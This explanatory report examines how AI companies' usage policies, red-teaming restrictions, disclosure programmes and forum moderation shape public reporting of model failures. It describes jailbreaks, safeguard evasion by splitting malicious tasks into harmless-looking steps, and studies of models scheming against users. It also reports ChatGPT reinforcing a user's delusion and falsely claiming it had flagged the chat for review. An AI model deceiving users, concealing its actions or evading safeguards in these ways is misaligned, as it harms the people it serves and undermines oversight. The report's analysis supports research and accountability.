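# How platform moderation rules shape public reporting of AI model failures

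## How an AI model's failure becomes publicly known

Companies test their AI models before release, but users keep finding faults afterwards. A chatbot may invent a court case, reinforce a user's delusion, or give instructions that its maker meant it to withhold. The first person to notice may be a customer, an academic or a hobbyist unconnected to the company. Rules partly determine whether anyone else hears about the failure. AI companies decide who may use a model and for what, which faults they want reported, and on what terms. Forum moderators decide which complaints stay up. These rules make models harder to misuse and can keep dangerous details private until the fault is fixed. Critics argue that they also keep some failures from public view, delay reports of others, and skew which ones become known.

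### From one user's screen to general knowledge

The decline of Claude Code in the spring of 2026 shows most of the steps. Claude Code is a programming tool that runs on the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. On March 4 the company lowered the amount of reasoning the tool did by default. On March 26 it shipped a change with a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Users noticed that the tool had become forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff began looking into complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary user feedback. Neither their own use of the tool nor their automated tests reproduced the problem at first, partly because two unrelated experiments masked the bug.

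Outsiders supplied much of the missing information. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, a user named Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had drifted from researching a problem first to editing first. The symptoms she described closely matched the company's later findings, although InfoQ (2026) noted that those findings did not verify every claim she made. By April 14 the complaints had reached the business press, in Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026). Anthropic published its full explanation on April 23, three days after the last fix and four weeks after the bug first shipped. Nolan's follow-up, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026), describes earlier company statements as implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge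 that it had not been transparent, and credited the fixes to users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or had "posted specific, reproducible examples online".

This case was easy in one respect, because users found the fault while using the model for work they had paid to do with it, and didn't have to break a rule. But someone testing whether a model will help build a weapon has to ask it for that help, which may itself breach the company's terms.

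The choice of where to report can matter as much as the finding. By May 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had spent nearly a month persuading Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. When he came out of the delusion, he told ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. It replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and offered full transcripts. Over three rounds of emails he received generic replies, including one on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The public learned of the case from Kashmir Hill's profile of him in *The New York Times*. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, later reconstructed the failed reports from more than a million words of transcript, with Brooks's permission.

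Brooks tried two routes before the press covered his story. Other routes include a company's developer forum, a scheme that pays for reports, a public site such as Reddit or X, an incident database (a public catalogue of AI failures), and an academic paper. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 formal reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accept anonymous reports, so a tester who broke a company's terms to find a flaw may have to give their name to the company that can close their account. Many researchers consulted for the paper did not know which routes existed, and many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block) end up on social media instead. The paper also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or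 pass them to competitors whose models may share the flaw.

Other people then have to confirm the claim. This is harder than with most software, because the same prompt can produce different answers and the company can change the model or its hidden instructions from one day to the next. Records of the chat help, but some are more reliable than others. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) treats public share links, which open a copy of a chat on the company's own site, as impossible to fake. Screenshots can be faked, but they can capture things a share link misses, such as a coding agent at work.

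### Access, reporting channel, publication

Rules bear on this path at three points, and different people write them at each.

The AI company controls access to the model. Its *usage policy* lists what people may and may not do with the system, and generally forbids more than the law does. Its *terms of service* are the contract a user accepts on signing up. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms, so the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. These rules can penalize *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws. A red-teamer who tries a jailbreak types much the same words as a criminal would, and an automated system that flags suspicious prompts may have little other information to distinguish them.

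AI models differ from earlier products most in how much the company controls access to them. Anyone can buy a kettle and test it without the maker's permission. People can use a search engine without an account, and can read much of what others post on social networks. Longpre and Kapoor's group point out that prominent AI models, by contrast, require an account and show their output only to the user who asked. An outsider therefore sees a handful of conversations, while the company can measure how often something happens across all of them. In late 2025, users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts that staff then looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, an increase no user could have measured.

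Failures are more publicly documented for models that people can download and run on their own machines. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined all 5,302 public GitHub issues for several such model series and, after three rounds of checking, kept 705 verified failures. Anyone can repeat this analysis, but the totals partly reflect each series' popularity and the size of its community.

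An AI company usually writes the rules for its own reporting channel, and a specialist platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd often handles the submissions. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* sets out how outsiders may test a company's systems and report what they find. A *bug bounty* is a disclosure programme that pays for reports within its scope. Both come from computer security, where the typical finding is a software flaw that lets an intruder read someone else's data. But in many AI model failures, the software works as built and the problem is what the model says or does.

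The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. It defines a *security vulnerability* as a problem that is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to malicious use in the near term, and fixable by a specific technical change. This includes the few most severe jailbreaks. *Behavioural flaws* cover most other problems, including flattery, deception, manipulation and harm to users' mental health. Keeping a vulnerability secret gives the company time to patch it, but keeping quiet about a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, such as a tendency to flatter users, may just leave users uninformed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that company programmes lean heavily towards security vulnerabilities.

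Some disclosure policies also contain a *safe harbour*, a promise to protect good-faith research. Good-faith research means testing that aims to find or fix a flaw and is designed to avoid harm. A *legal* safe harbour promises that the company will not sue such researchers, while a *technical* one promises that they will keep their accounts or get them back on appeal. A researcher with only legal protection can still lose access to the model.

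Governments have begun to require AI companies to report incidents, but these reports have so far added little to public knowledge. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted three jurisdictions with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026: the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. Reports under the EU's AI Act go to the authorities, who have no mandate to consolidate or publish them. The California and New York laws cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents, and they don't require public disclosure either.

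AI companies have the least say at the publication stage, though they can delete posts on the developer forums and chat servers they run. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write each community's rules, under site-wide rules that Reddit sets. Editors decide what enters an incident database or a newspaper, and reviewers decide what a conference accepts. Testers also set rules for themselves. Transluce will generally hold back a security vulnerability in a public system for no more than 60 days after telling the developer. It reserves the right to give no advance notice to companies that offer no safe harbour or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers.

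### Four ways the record can go wrong

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. Written as a simple product,

R = E × h × p

where R is the number of recorded failures, E the amount of use, h the rate of failure per use, and p the chance that a failure reaches the record. Rules about testing and posting act on p. But rules against misuse should also lower h, which is why companies have them. If the count falls after a company tightens its policy, the model may be doing less harm, or fewer people may be telling. The count alone cannot settle which.

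Suppression lowers p most directly, because the failure never becomes public. A tester may decide not to run the test, run it and not report the result, or post the result and have a moderator remove it before anyone copies it. Delay means that the failure becomes public later than it would have without the rule. Some delays are deliberate and useful, such as Transluce's 60 days, so a long gap between discovery and publication doesn't prove harm.

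Diversion happens when someone reports the failure where few people can see it. Brooks's emails to OpenAI would have been an example if he had stopped there. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, summarising informal discussions among themselves and fellow researchers, describe another example, in which people unsure of the rules share their findings only with a few close contacts. From outside, diversion is easy to mistake for suppression, but it needs a different remedy because the report already exists and somebody could publish it.

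Distortion arises when p differs between kinds of failure. The public record then misstates their proportions, even if it includes many failures. The same group of researchers describe colleagues who test milder text prompts rather than more disturbing images because they fear the consequences. Distortion also has causes unrelated to company rules. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its method favours acute and alarming events and under-counts harms that build slowly, such as dependency. Slow harms seldom involve a single event that someone could report. Anyone who blames platform rules for a gap in the record has to account for this selection first.

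### Counting what nobody reported

Each kind of evidence on these effects has gaps. Researchers can describe what they avoided and why, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues concede that their discussions left out people who had stayed out of the work altogether because of legal uncertainty. Company policies show what a company may do to a tester, but little about how often it does so. Reported bans come from people willing to complain in public.

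The AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 reports, and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, holds over 17,000 incidents. Both rely on news coverage, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cautions that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The number of entries is also a poor measure of how often failures occur, because one entry can represent many conversations. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the entries were individual cases and three were safety tests. The other three probably account for most of that range, and one of them is based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

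Social media posts come closer to the moment of discovery. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched 183,420 transcripts shared on X and identified 698 incidents over six months in which AI systems had pursued goals against their users' wishes, concealed what they were doing, or both. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) filtered 5.7 million Reddit posts down to 575,000 about harms from AI. They warn that Reddit's users are younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general public. They also excluded posts containing only generic complaints about account access or corporate policies, which was reasonable for a study of harms but removed some of the posts most relevant to a study of moderation. Posts that moderators delete quickly may never enter such a collection.

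Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between two independent lists of cases to estimate the total, including cases on neither list. This method works poorly for AI failures because the main databases draw on the same news stories, so a failure missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Trends are somewhat more reliable than totals because a constant bias largely cancels out when comparing one year with the next, but not if moderation rules changed in between.

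*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what somebody publicly reported or volunteered, while developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. An outside auditor with access to developers' logs could look for failures that users saw and never mentioned. The logs would not show tests that researchers decided not to run.

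## Why rules against misuse might silence testers, and what surveys of researchers show

Critics of AI companies' usage policies argue that the policies deter some researchers from testing models or publishing what they find. They call this a *chilling effect*, meaning people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear a penalty. Security researchers, who look for flaws in ordinary software, made the same complaint long before ChatGPT, and most of the survey figures come from them.

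### From a banned act to a missing report

Longpre and colleagues set out the argument in their 2024 paper on safe harbours for AI testers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A usage policy bans an act, such as getting a model to write hate speech, whatever the user's purpose.
2. A tester who wants to know whether the model will write hate speech has to ask for some, and so breaks the policy.
3. The company can then sue, or close the tester's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.
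4. Losing the account ends all the work the tester did with it, including work that broke no rule.
5. Some testers therefore don't run the test, and others run it but don't publish the result.

Anyone can check the early steps against the companies' published terms. Step 5 is a claim about how people behave, and a tester might sensibly ignore a rule that the company seldom enforces. Suppose the test is worth v to the tester, who thinks there is a probability q of a ban that would cost L. Someone who simply weighs gains against losses will go ahead if

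v > q × L

For a researcher whose thesis depends on one company's model, L is large, so even a small q may be enough to prevent the test. This could explain why many researchers were hesitant about red-teaming OpenAI's models even though, according to Longpre and colleagues, enforcement there was "often lax". A companion post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, adds that the risk of losing an account may deter people even without the risk of a lawsuit. Publishing makes a ban more likely, because the company can learn from a signed paper who broke the policy and how, so a researcher may run a test but not publish the result.

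A ban also does more harm to a scientist who publishes under their own name, and can't easily return under a new one, than to someone with a stock of throwaway accounts. Longpre and colleagues argue that honest testers may avoid weaknesses that malicious users continue to exploit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was working from subscriptions under new identities.

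Bans can still help, because less determined users may give up after losing one account. A rule that stops half of the malicious users might be worth having even if it stops more than half of the honest testers, depending on how much harm the malicious users would have done and how much the testers would have found.

### What the record would look like

Deterring testers could distort the public record of model failures. Suppose a model has 100 factual failures, such as made-up court cases, and 100 harmful-output failures, such as usable instructions for making a poison. People report half of the factual failures, which they run into during ordinary use, but only a tenth of the harmful ones, because looking for them breaks the usage policy. The record then contains 50 factual failures and 10 harmful ones. A reader might conclude that the model invents facts five times as often as it gives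 dangerous help, even though the two are equally common.

Now suppose the company promises not to ban good-faith testers, and the reporting rate for harmful failures rises from 10% to 30%. Recorded harmful failures triple, from 10 to 30, though the model hasn't changed. If the company had also fixed half of the harmful failures in the meantime, people would report 15 of the remaining 50. Recorded harmful failures would then have risen by 50%, even though the model had half as many as before.

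In the example, the rules cause the whole gap between the two reporting rates, which is almost certainly too simple. Few people ask a chatbot about poisons, and someone who gets a useful answer may not want to tell anyone. If people would report only 15% of harmful failures without any rules, the rules account for just 5 of the 90 missing reports. A survey showing that testers are frightened is therefore weak evidence of how much the rules reduce reporting, unless it also records what those testers did differently.

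### Why companies ban the act and not the purpose

Companies usually can't see a user's purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives five examples from biology. In one, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to look for mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such research can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

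Another user spent weeks and thousands of messages discussing experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given mainly clerical help. In a third case, Claude took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on how poxviruses disable the immune system. The filters did not block it because the research focused on weakening the virus. The remaining users were building a database of venoms and redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes.

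Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts but wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their names, institutions and countries. It did this partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

These users were trying to do scientific work, and there is no sign that they were testing Claude for flaws. They had also disguised their location, which broke a rule that is easier to check than intent. In the venom and toxin cases, this was the formal reason for the bans. The filters had let most of that work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from obtaining known catastrophic weapons. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

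The cases support the company's claim that intent is hard to determine. They also lend some support to the critics, because a filter that can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher probably can't identify a red-teamer either. Anthropic partly agrees. It concludes that in highly technical fields a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only users it has verified should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

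The wording of a single prompt can make a user seem more or less dangerous than they are. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because skilled ones hide their aims. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user in Iran who was building malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. A red-teamer who bluntly asks for something forbidden may therefore look more suspicious than a competent attacker.

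Companies also worry that other people will reuse whatever testers publish. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes an earlier study in which 78 jailbreak prompts from a single website consistently got past ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios. It also describes an experiment with 92 participants in which people with no specific technical training managed to jailbreak models. But developers read the same public collections and used them to find gaps in their own safeguards. The danger of reuse is a good reason to control when and how testers publish a working jailbreak, but a weaker reason to forbid the test, since a tester who reports privately gives attackers nothing to copy.

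Anyone can claim to be doing research. Anthropic describes an extortionist who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Another user, who wanted help with a weapon for intercepting torpedoes, posed as a US defence manufacturer. Anthropic believes the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

Longpre and colleagues reply that companies could judge testers by their conduct afterwards, such as whether they reported the flaw promptly and avoided harming anyone. Testers' stated purpose would then matter less, though somebody would still have to review their conduct. Longpre and colleagues concede that it is difficult to separate researchers from malicious users without placing a notable burden on the company.

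### What AI testers say

Longpre and colleagues sorted their observations from informal discussions with other researchers into six themes, three of which concern how fear or uncertainty affects the work itself.

The theme most relevant to the argument is a chilling effect on research. Many researchers wait until someone else has tested a system without getting into trouble, then keep their own work within the same limits. This suggests that a single well-known ban, or one well-known study that went unpunished, could influence many people who were not involved.

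Disclosure was affected in a similar way, with researchers unsure whether to release their findings, their methods or the exploit itself. Some shared too little, making their work harder to reproduce, and the most sensitive findings tended to have the longest delays. Researchers also had an incentive to work on less important problems, such as the milder text prompts mentioned earlier. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to fear of how the research community would react, so a change in company policy might not remove it.

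The other themes are about the conditions in which testers work:

- **Favouritism.** Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. People without such connections might hear nothing back, perhaps because the companies had assigned few staff to a long queue of applications.
- **Unclear norms.** Researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and about which kinds of red teaming were acceptable. The chance of getting any reply to a report varied greatly between companies.
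- **A choice between open and closed models.** Researchers wanted to test products with millions of users, but rigorous work often requires a look inside the model and a version that doesn't change. With a closed product, they may not even be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model, a separate filter or the user interface.

The last of these problems would exist even if no company ever banned a tester, but it also interacts with the risk of a ban. In early 2024, most of the research the group knew of focused on OpenAI's models, which were popular and capable, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without an account that could be banned.

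The six themes are suggestive but thin evidence. Longpre and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how many mentioned each theme. They call the sample skewed because it leaves out people who stayed out of the work, which would tend to understate deterrence. But the paper also argues for a change in company policy, and its writers and their colleagues had reason to remember experiences that supported it. The paper doesn't include enough information to determine which bias is larger.

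In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that researchers outside the elite laboratories feared for their job prospects at AI companies as well as for their accounts. A promise to restore accounts would not remove the fear about jobs. He had also heard from academics who rushed to post their findings on Twitter before anyone else could claim them. Such competition speeds up publication regardless of usage policies.

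Interviews by Inie and colleagues suggest much less fear. Between December 2022 and January 2023, they spoke to 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They first approached people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about harm. Participants shared their discoveries freely, and failures of new models became public within hours of each major release.

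This is hard to reconcile with any claim that rules had silenced testers in general. Inie and colleagues indexed the interviews with 265 tags, and their published list includes "fun", "popularity" and "responsible disclosure" but no tag for account bans or legal risk. The absence is weak evidence, though, because they were studying what red-teamers do and why, rather than what holds people back. They also recruited people who were already posting in public, who were the least likely to have been silenced. And the interviews began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so participants had little time to see how companies would enforce their rules.

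### Fear and behaviour in software security

Security researchers have answered more systematic surveys. The largest one with a published questionnaire comes from the Awareness and Adoption Group, a working group of companies, researchers and civil-liberties organisations convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports answers from 414 researchers in 2016, about half of them in the United States. The survey asked which reasons for hesitation came to mind when they considered reporting a flaw, and they could tick as many as they liked. Sixty per cent ticked concern about a threat of legal action.

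The group also asked how respondents usually disclosed the flaws they found. Ninety-two per cent reported to the vendor or worked through a third party, 4% went straight to the public, and 4% told nobody. The report concludes that fear of legal action, though common, "is not a barrier per se" but may lead researchers to depart from their usual practice.

These figures could still understate how often researchers stay silent. The group recruited through the press, social media and personal networks, and it warned that its respondents probably had more experience of disclosure than most. People who had given up security research out of fear were unlikely to answer. The disclosure question also covered only usual behaviour, so the 92% would include someone who reports nine flaws but withholds the tenth because it is the most likely to provoke a lawsuit. The questions were about reporting flaws,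 so they could not detect tests that nobody had attempted.

The survey also found that more than a quarter of the researchers had published a flaw because the vendor missed a deadline, a reason that has little to do with the law. Another 20% had considered doing so. Fear may also lead to publication. CircleID's *Experts Urge Support for Security Researchers, Call a Stop to Intimidation Efforts* (2018) quotes an open letter in which more than fifty experts and advocates argued that fear of retribution leads researchers to release flaws publicly and anonymously instead of coordinating with the company. If they are right, legal threats could increase the number of public reports while giving companies less time to fix the problem. However, the letter is advocacy, and the excerpt gives no count of such releases.

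In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues tried to reduce the problem of leading questions. They emailed people who had posted to public mailing lists about software vulnerabilities, and described the survey as a study of the challenges such researchers face. More than 100 vulnerability researchers took part. They used a slider to rate their agreement with five statements about obstacles to their work, shown in random order. Only one concerned legal challenges, and the other four were distractors that made the study's purpose harder to guess. Legal risk was a significant concern for many respondents, and almost a quarter had faced legal threats or action because of their research.

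In a test by the same team, two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer technology, including printers, drones and smart-home devices, asking permission to look for security flaws in a named product. Excluding companies that might never have seen the request and exchanges the team ended itself, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028), but with only four researchers, their individual reputations may explain some of it.

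Of the 15 companies that gave permission, only two imposed no conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published findings, and two required a confidentiality agreement.

Three researchers who had agreed to send the requests for the study later withdrew. Two of them feared retribution from the companies, because they or their staff dealt with manufacturers regularly and some of their projects relied on corporate money. They declined even to ask for permission, so a survey of reported flaws or lawsuits would have missed them.

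In *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% said that they or their employer had received a threat of legal action. That is nearly triple the 2017 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the newer question includes threats to employers and the respondents include journalists who cover leaks and criminal gangs. The sample of journalists was also small. One newcomer made up roughly 5% of it, which implies about twenty journalists in total. Despite these threats, 74% of the researchers put their names on their published work.

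### How much carries over to AI models

The software surveys are most useful as a warning that the number of researchers who are afraid is not a measure of how many stay silent. Academics' advantage over independent researchers also fits the favouritism that AI researchers described to Longpre and colleagues. In both fields, researchers backed by an institution seem to get permission more easily.

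However, the surveys ask mainly about legal action, which is expensive and slow for a company to pursue. An AI company can close an account at almost no cost, so a ban is a more realistic threat than a lawsuit. A banned tester can't check whether a later version of the model has the same fault, but a ban is less ruinous than a lawsuit, and the tester may be able to switch to another company's model or to one they can download. None of these surveys asked AI researchers whether a ban, or the fear of one, had stopped a particular test, so the net effect is unknown.

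AI probably has no equivalent of the 92% who coordinated disclosure. Those security researchers had vendors and coordinating bodies to report to, and an established custom of doing so. In his talk, Longpre asked whom a researcher should tell about an attack that works on several companies' models, and described people hunting for individual employees' email addresses.

AI rules also affect people who don't consider themselves security researchers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which examines several companies' terms, suggests that the greatest difficulty for researchers may be how much those terms differ between companies. It gives the example of psychologists, who sometimes deceive participants in experiments and can't be sure whether Anthropic's restrictions on deceptive techniques apply to them.

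If fear of a ban deters testers, it probably deters some more than others. A hobbyist who jailbreaks models for fun loses little if their account is banned, while an academic may lose years of work that depend on the account. The academic is also more likely to run the same test thousands of times, measure how often the model fails, and publish the result under their own name. Fear of a ban could therefore leave the public with plenty of jailbreak screenshots but too few careful measurements of failure rates.

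## What usage policies and terms of service forbid testers to do

Testers have more reason to fear losing their accounts when a company reserves the right to close them. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the published terms of seven AI developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven had a usage policy, but none clearly promised legal protection for research into everything the policy prohibited. Anthropic and Meta limited their safe harbours to security research, and each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous.

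The comparison also covered what happened after a suspected violation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much about how they enforced their policies. Google and Inflection gave users only a general explanation when they blocked a request. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, but no company did all three. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) gives similar figures for ten leading developers in 2023, of which three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users a justification when they did so.

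Cohere had no safe harbour, but its usage policy made a clear exception for stress testing and adversarial attacks, as long as testers reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the result responsibly. OpenAI's position was less clear. The company welcomed outside evaluation of its products in its publication policy, but its usage policy banned much of what an evaluator might need to do. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about exemptions for research and got no reply.

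### The terms in late 2026

The table below updates the comparison for five of those companies and adds xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now operates as SpaceXSI. The first two columns of answers come from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026). The answers on bans and appeals also draw on help pages from OpenAI and Google and on SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). OpenAI's current policy took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's took effect on November 12, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

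| Company | Bypassing safeguards | Exception for research | Reason given for a ban | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, as is "unsolicited safety testing" | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Email notice; a help page lists common reasons | Link in the email, or an online form |
| Anthropic | Banned without prior authorization | Only with that authorization | No commitment in the usage policy | None named in the usage policy |
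| Google | Banned | Google "may make exceptions", including for scientific reasons | Notice of a confirmed violation | Link in the notice |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Banned | None | No commitment in the usage policy | None named in the usage policy |
| SpaceXSI | Banned, as is "adversarial prompting" | Members of an official red team, or written consent | No commitment; may close accounts without notice | By email |
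| Midjourney | No specific ban, but many of the outputs a tester would seek are off limits | None | No commitment; may ban "for any reason" | None named in the terms |

None of these usage policies defines good-faith research. Where an exception exists, the company decides who qualifies.

Google's exception is the only one that a tester might claim without asking first. It covers educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and cases where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google added this language in December 2024 but described the rewrite in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* as leaving enforcement unchanged, so it may already have been making such exceptions. The policy doesn't explain how to claim one, and a researcher can't know before running a test whether Google will excuse it.

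OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" in the same list as terrorism, weapons development and real-money gambling. It doesn't define the phrase, and a broad reading would cover a student who asks ChatGPT a hundred ordinary medical questions to see how often the answers are dangerous, without bypassing any safeguards. The same policy allows "research" and "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only within the limits of a section about training rival models, and it's unclear whether that permission overrides the ban on safety testing. The ban probably predates the policy's October 2026 changes, since the changelog doesn't mention safety testing among them.

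"Unsolicited" suggests that OpenAI accepts tests it has invited, for example through a bug bounty. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards alongside threats and weapons development among the uses it may prohibit. There is a reasonable case for allowing only invited tests, since others can reuse a jailbreak and anyone can claim to be doing research, but these reasons apply much better to jailbreaks than to the student's medical questions.

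Anthropic's wording also covers simple requests. It counts "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as a way of bypassing the safeguards, with jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that the model will read) as examples. Yet Anthropic asks users to report harmful outputs by email or through a button in the product. Under these rules, users can report a harmful answer they come across by accident, but they need permission before deliberately trying to produce one.

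An earlier version of SpaceXSI's policy, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, allowed people to circumvent safeguards if they belonged to an official red team or had the company's "official blessing". SpaceXSI now requires "official written consent", which is harder to obtain but lets testers prove later that they had permission.

### Suspicion, notice and appeal

An older version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allowed the company to suspend users "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. Anthropic can now act if it suspects a violation, so it needs less evidence to act against a tester whose prompts look malicious. But it has also added warnings to its list of possible responses, and now states that running into a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation.

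Google warns on its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and documents. Developers who reach Google's models through an API, which lets their own software send prompts, are monitored separately. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations, and staff may review a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". A careful experiment that repeats a forbidden request thousands of times fits that description better than a single malicious request does.

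Google now has an appeals process, an improvement since 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found none. They did find one at Midjourney, but Midjourney's current terms don't mention one, though the company may still hear appeals informally.

None of the three published appeals procedures includes a deadline for a decision or a review by anyone outside the company. OpenAI invites users to include context about how they used the service, so a researcher can at least explain the purpose of a test. It also sends warnings for some violations before closing an account. SpaceXSI may close an account without notice, at its "sole discretion", if it determines that the user broke its rules or could harm the company or anyone else. Its appeals go to a general support address.

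Testers can run Meta's downloadable Llama models without an account, but the ban on circumventing safety measures still applies as a condition of use. Meta also offers models through its own API under separate terms, which it revised in August 2026 and again in October. According to a ConductAtlas comparison, the July and August versions both listed restrictions that apply "unless expressly permitted by Meta". Under an excerpt of the API terms on ConductAtlas, Meta may also sue users in their own country over efforts to engage with its services "in unauthorized ways", which is broad enough to cover a red-teamer.

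### One owner for the model and the forum

People can use Grok through SpaceXSI's website or inside the social network X, and the contract depends on which they choose. SpaceXSI says that X's terms govern Grok on X. As of January 2026, the two companies had a common owner. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* describes xAI as X's parent company and Grok as fully integrated into the network.

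X changed its terms on January 15, 2026. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company's summary for users, mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes a more specific new clause from the terms themselves, which defines misuse to include attempts to bypass the platform's controls through jailbreaking, "prompt engineering, or injection". The 2024 terms had no comparable wording. According to PiunikaWeb, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator spotted the change, around the time that Reddit banned a large jailbreaking community.

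X's clause, as CryptoSlate quotes it, covers prompt engineering only when someone uses it to try to get around X's controls. Without that limit the phrase would be alarming, because prompt engineering usually just means wording a request carefully. The quoted clause also doesn't clearly stop anyone from using X to post a jailbreak of ChatGPT or Claude.

For someone testing Grok on X, though, the clause makes a ban more damaging. If OpenAI closes a tester's ChatGPT account, the tester can still describe the failure to followers on X, but if X suspends someone for jailbreaking Grok there, that person loses both access to Grok on X and their audience. This could also affect research that uses X as a source, such as Shaffer Shane and colleagues' search for scheming in shared transcripts. If people testing Grok became more cautious about posting on X than people testing other models, such a study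 would undercount Grok's failures relative to other models'.

### Permission through an intermediary

Many researchers want to run the same test on several companies' models. OpenRouter, which provides access to many models through one account, bans red teaming without prior approval. The company's *Red Teaming* describes such testing as a valuable part of safety research and says the restriction exists because most model providers' terms don't support it.

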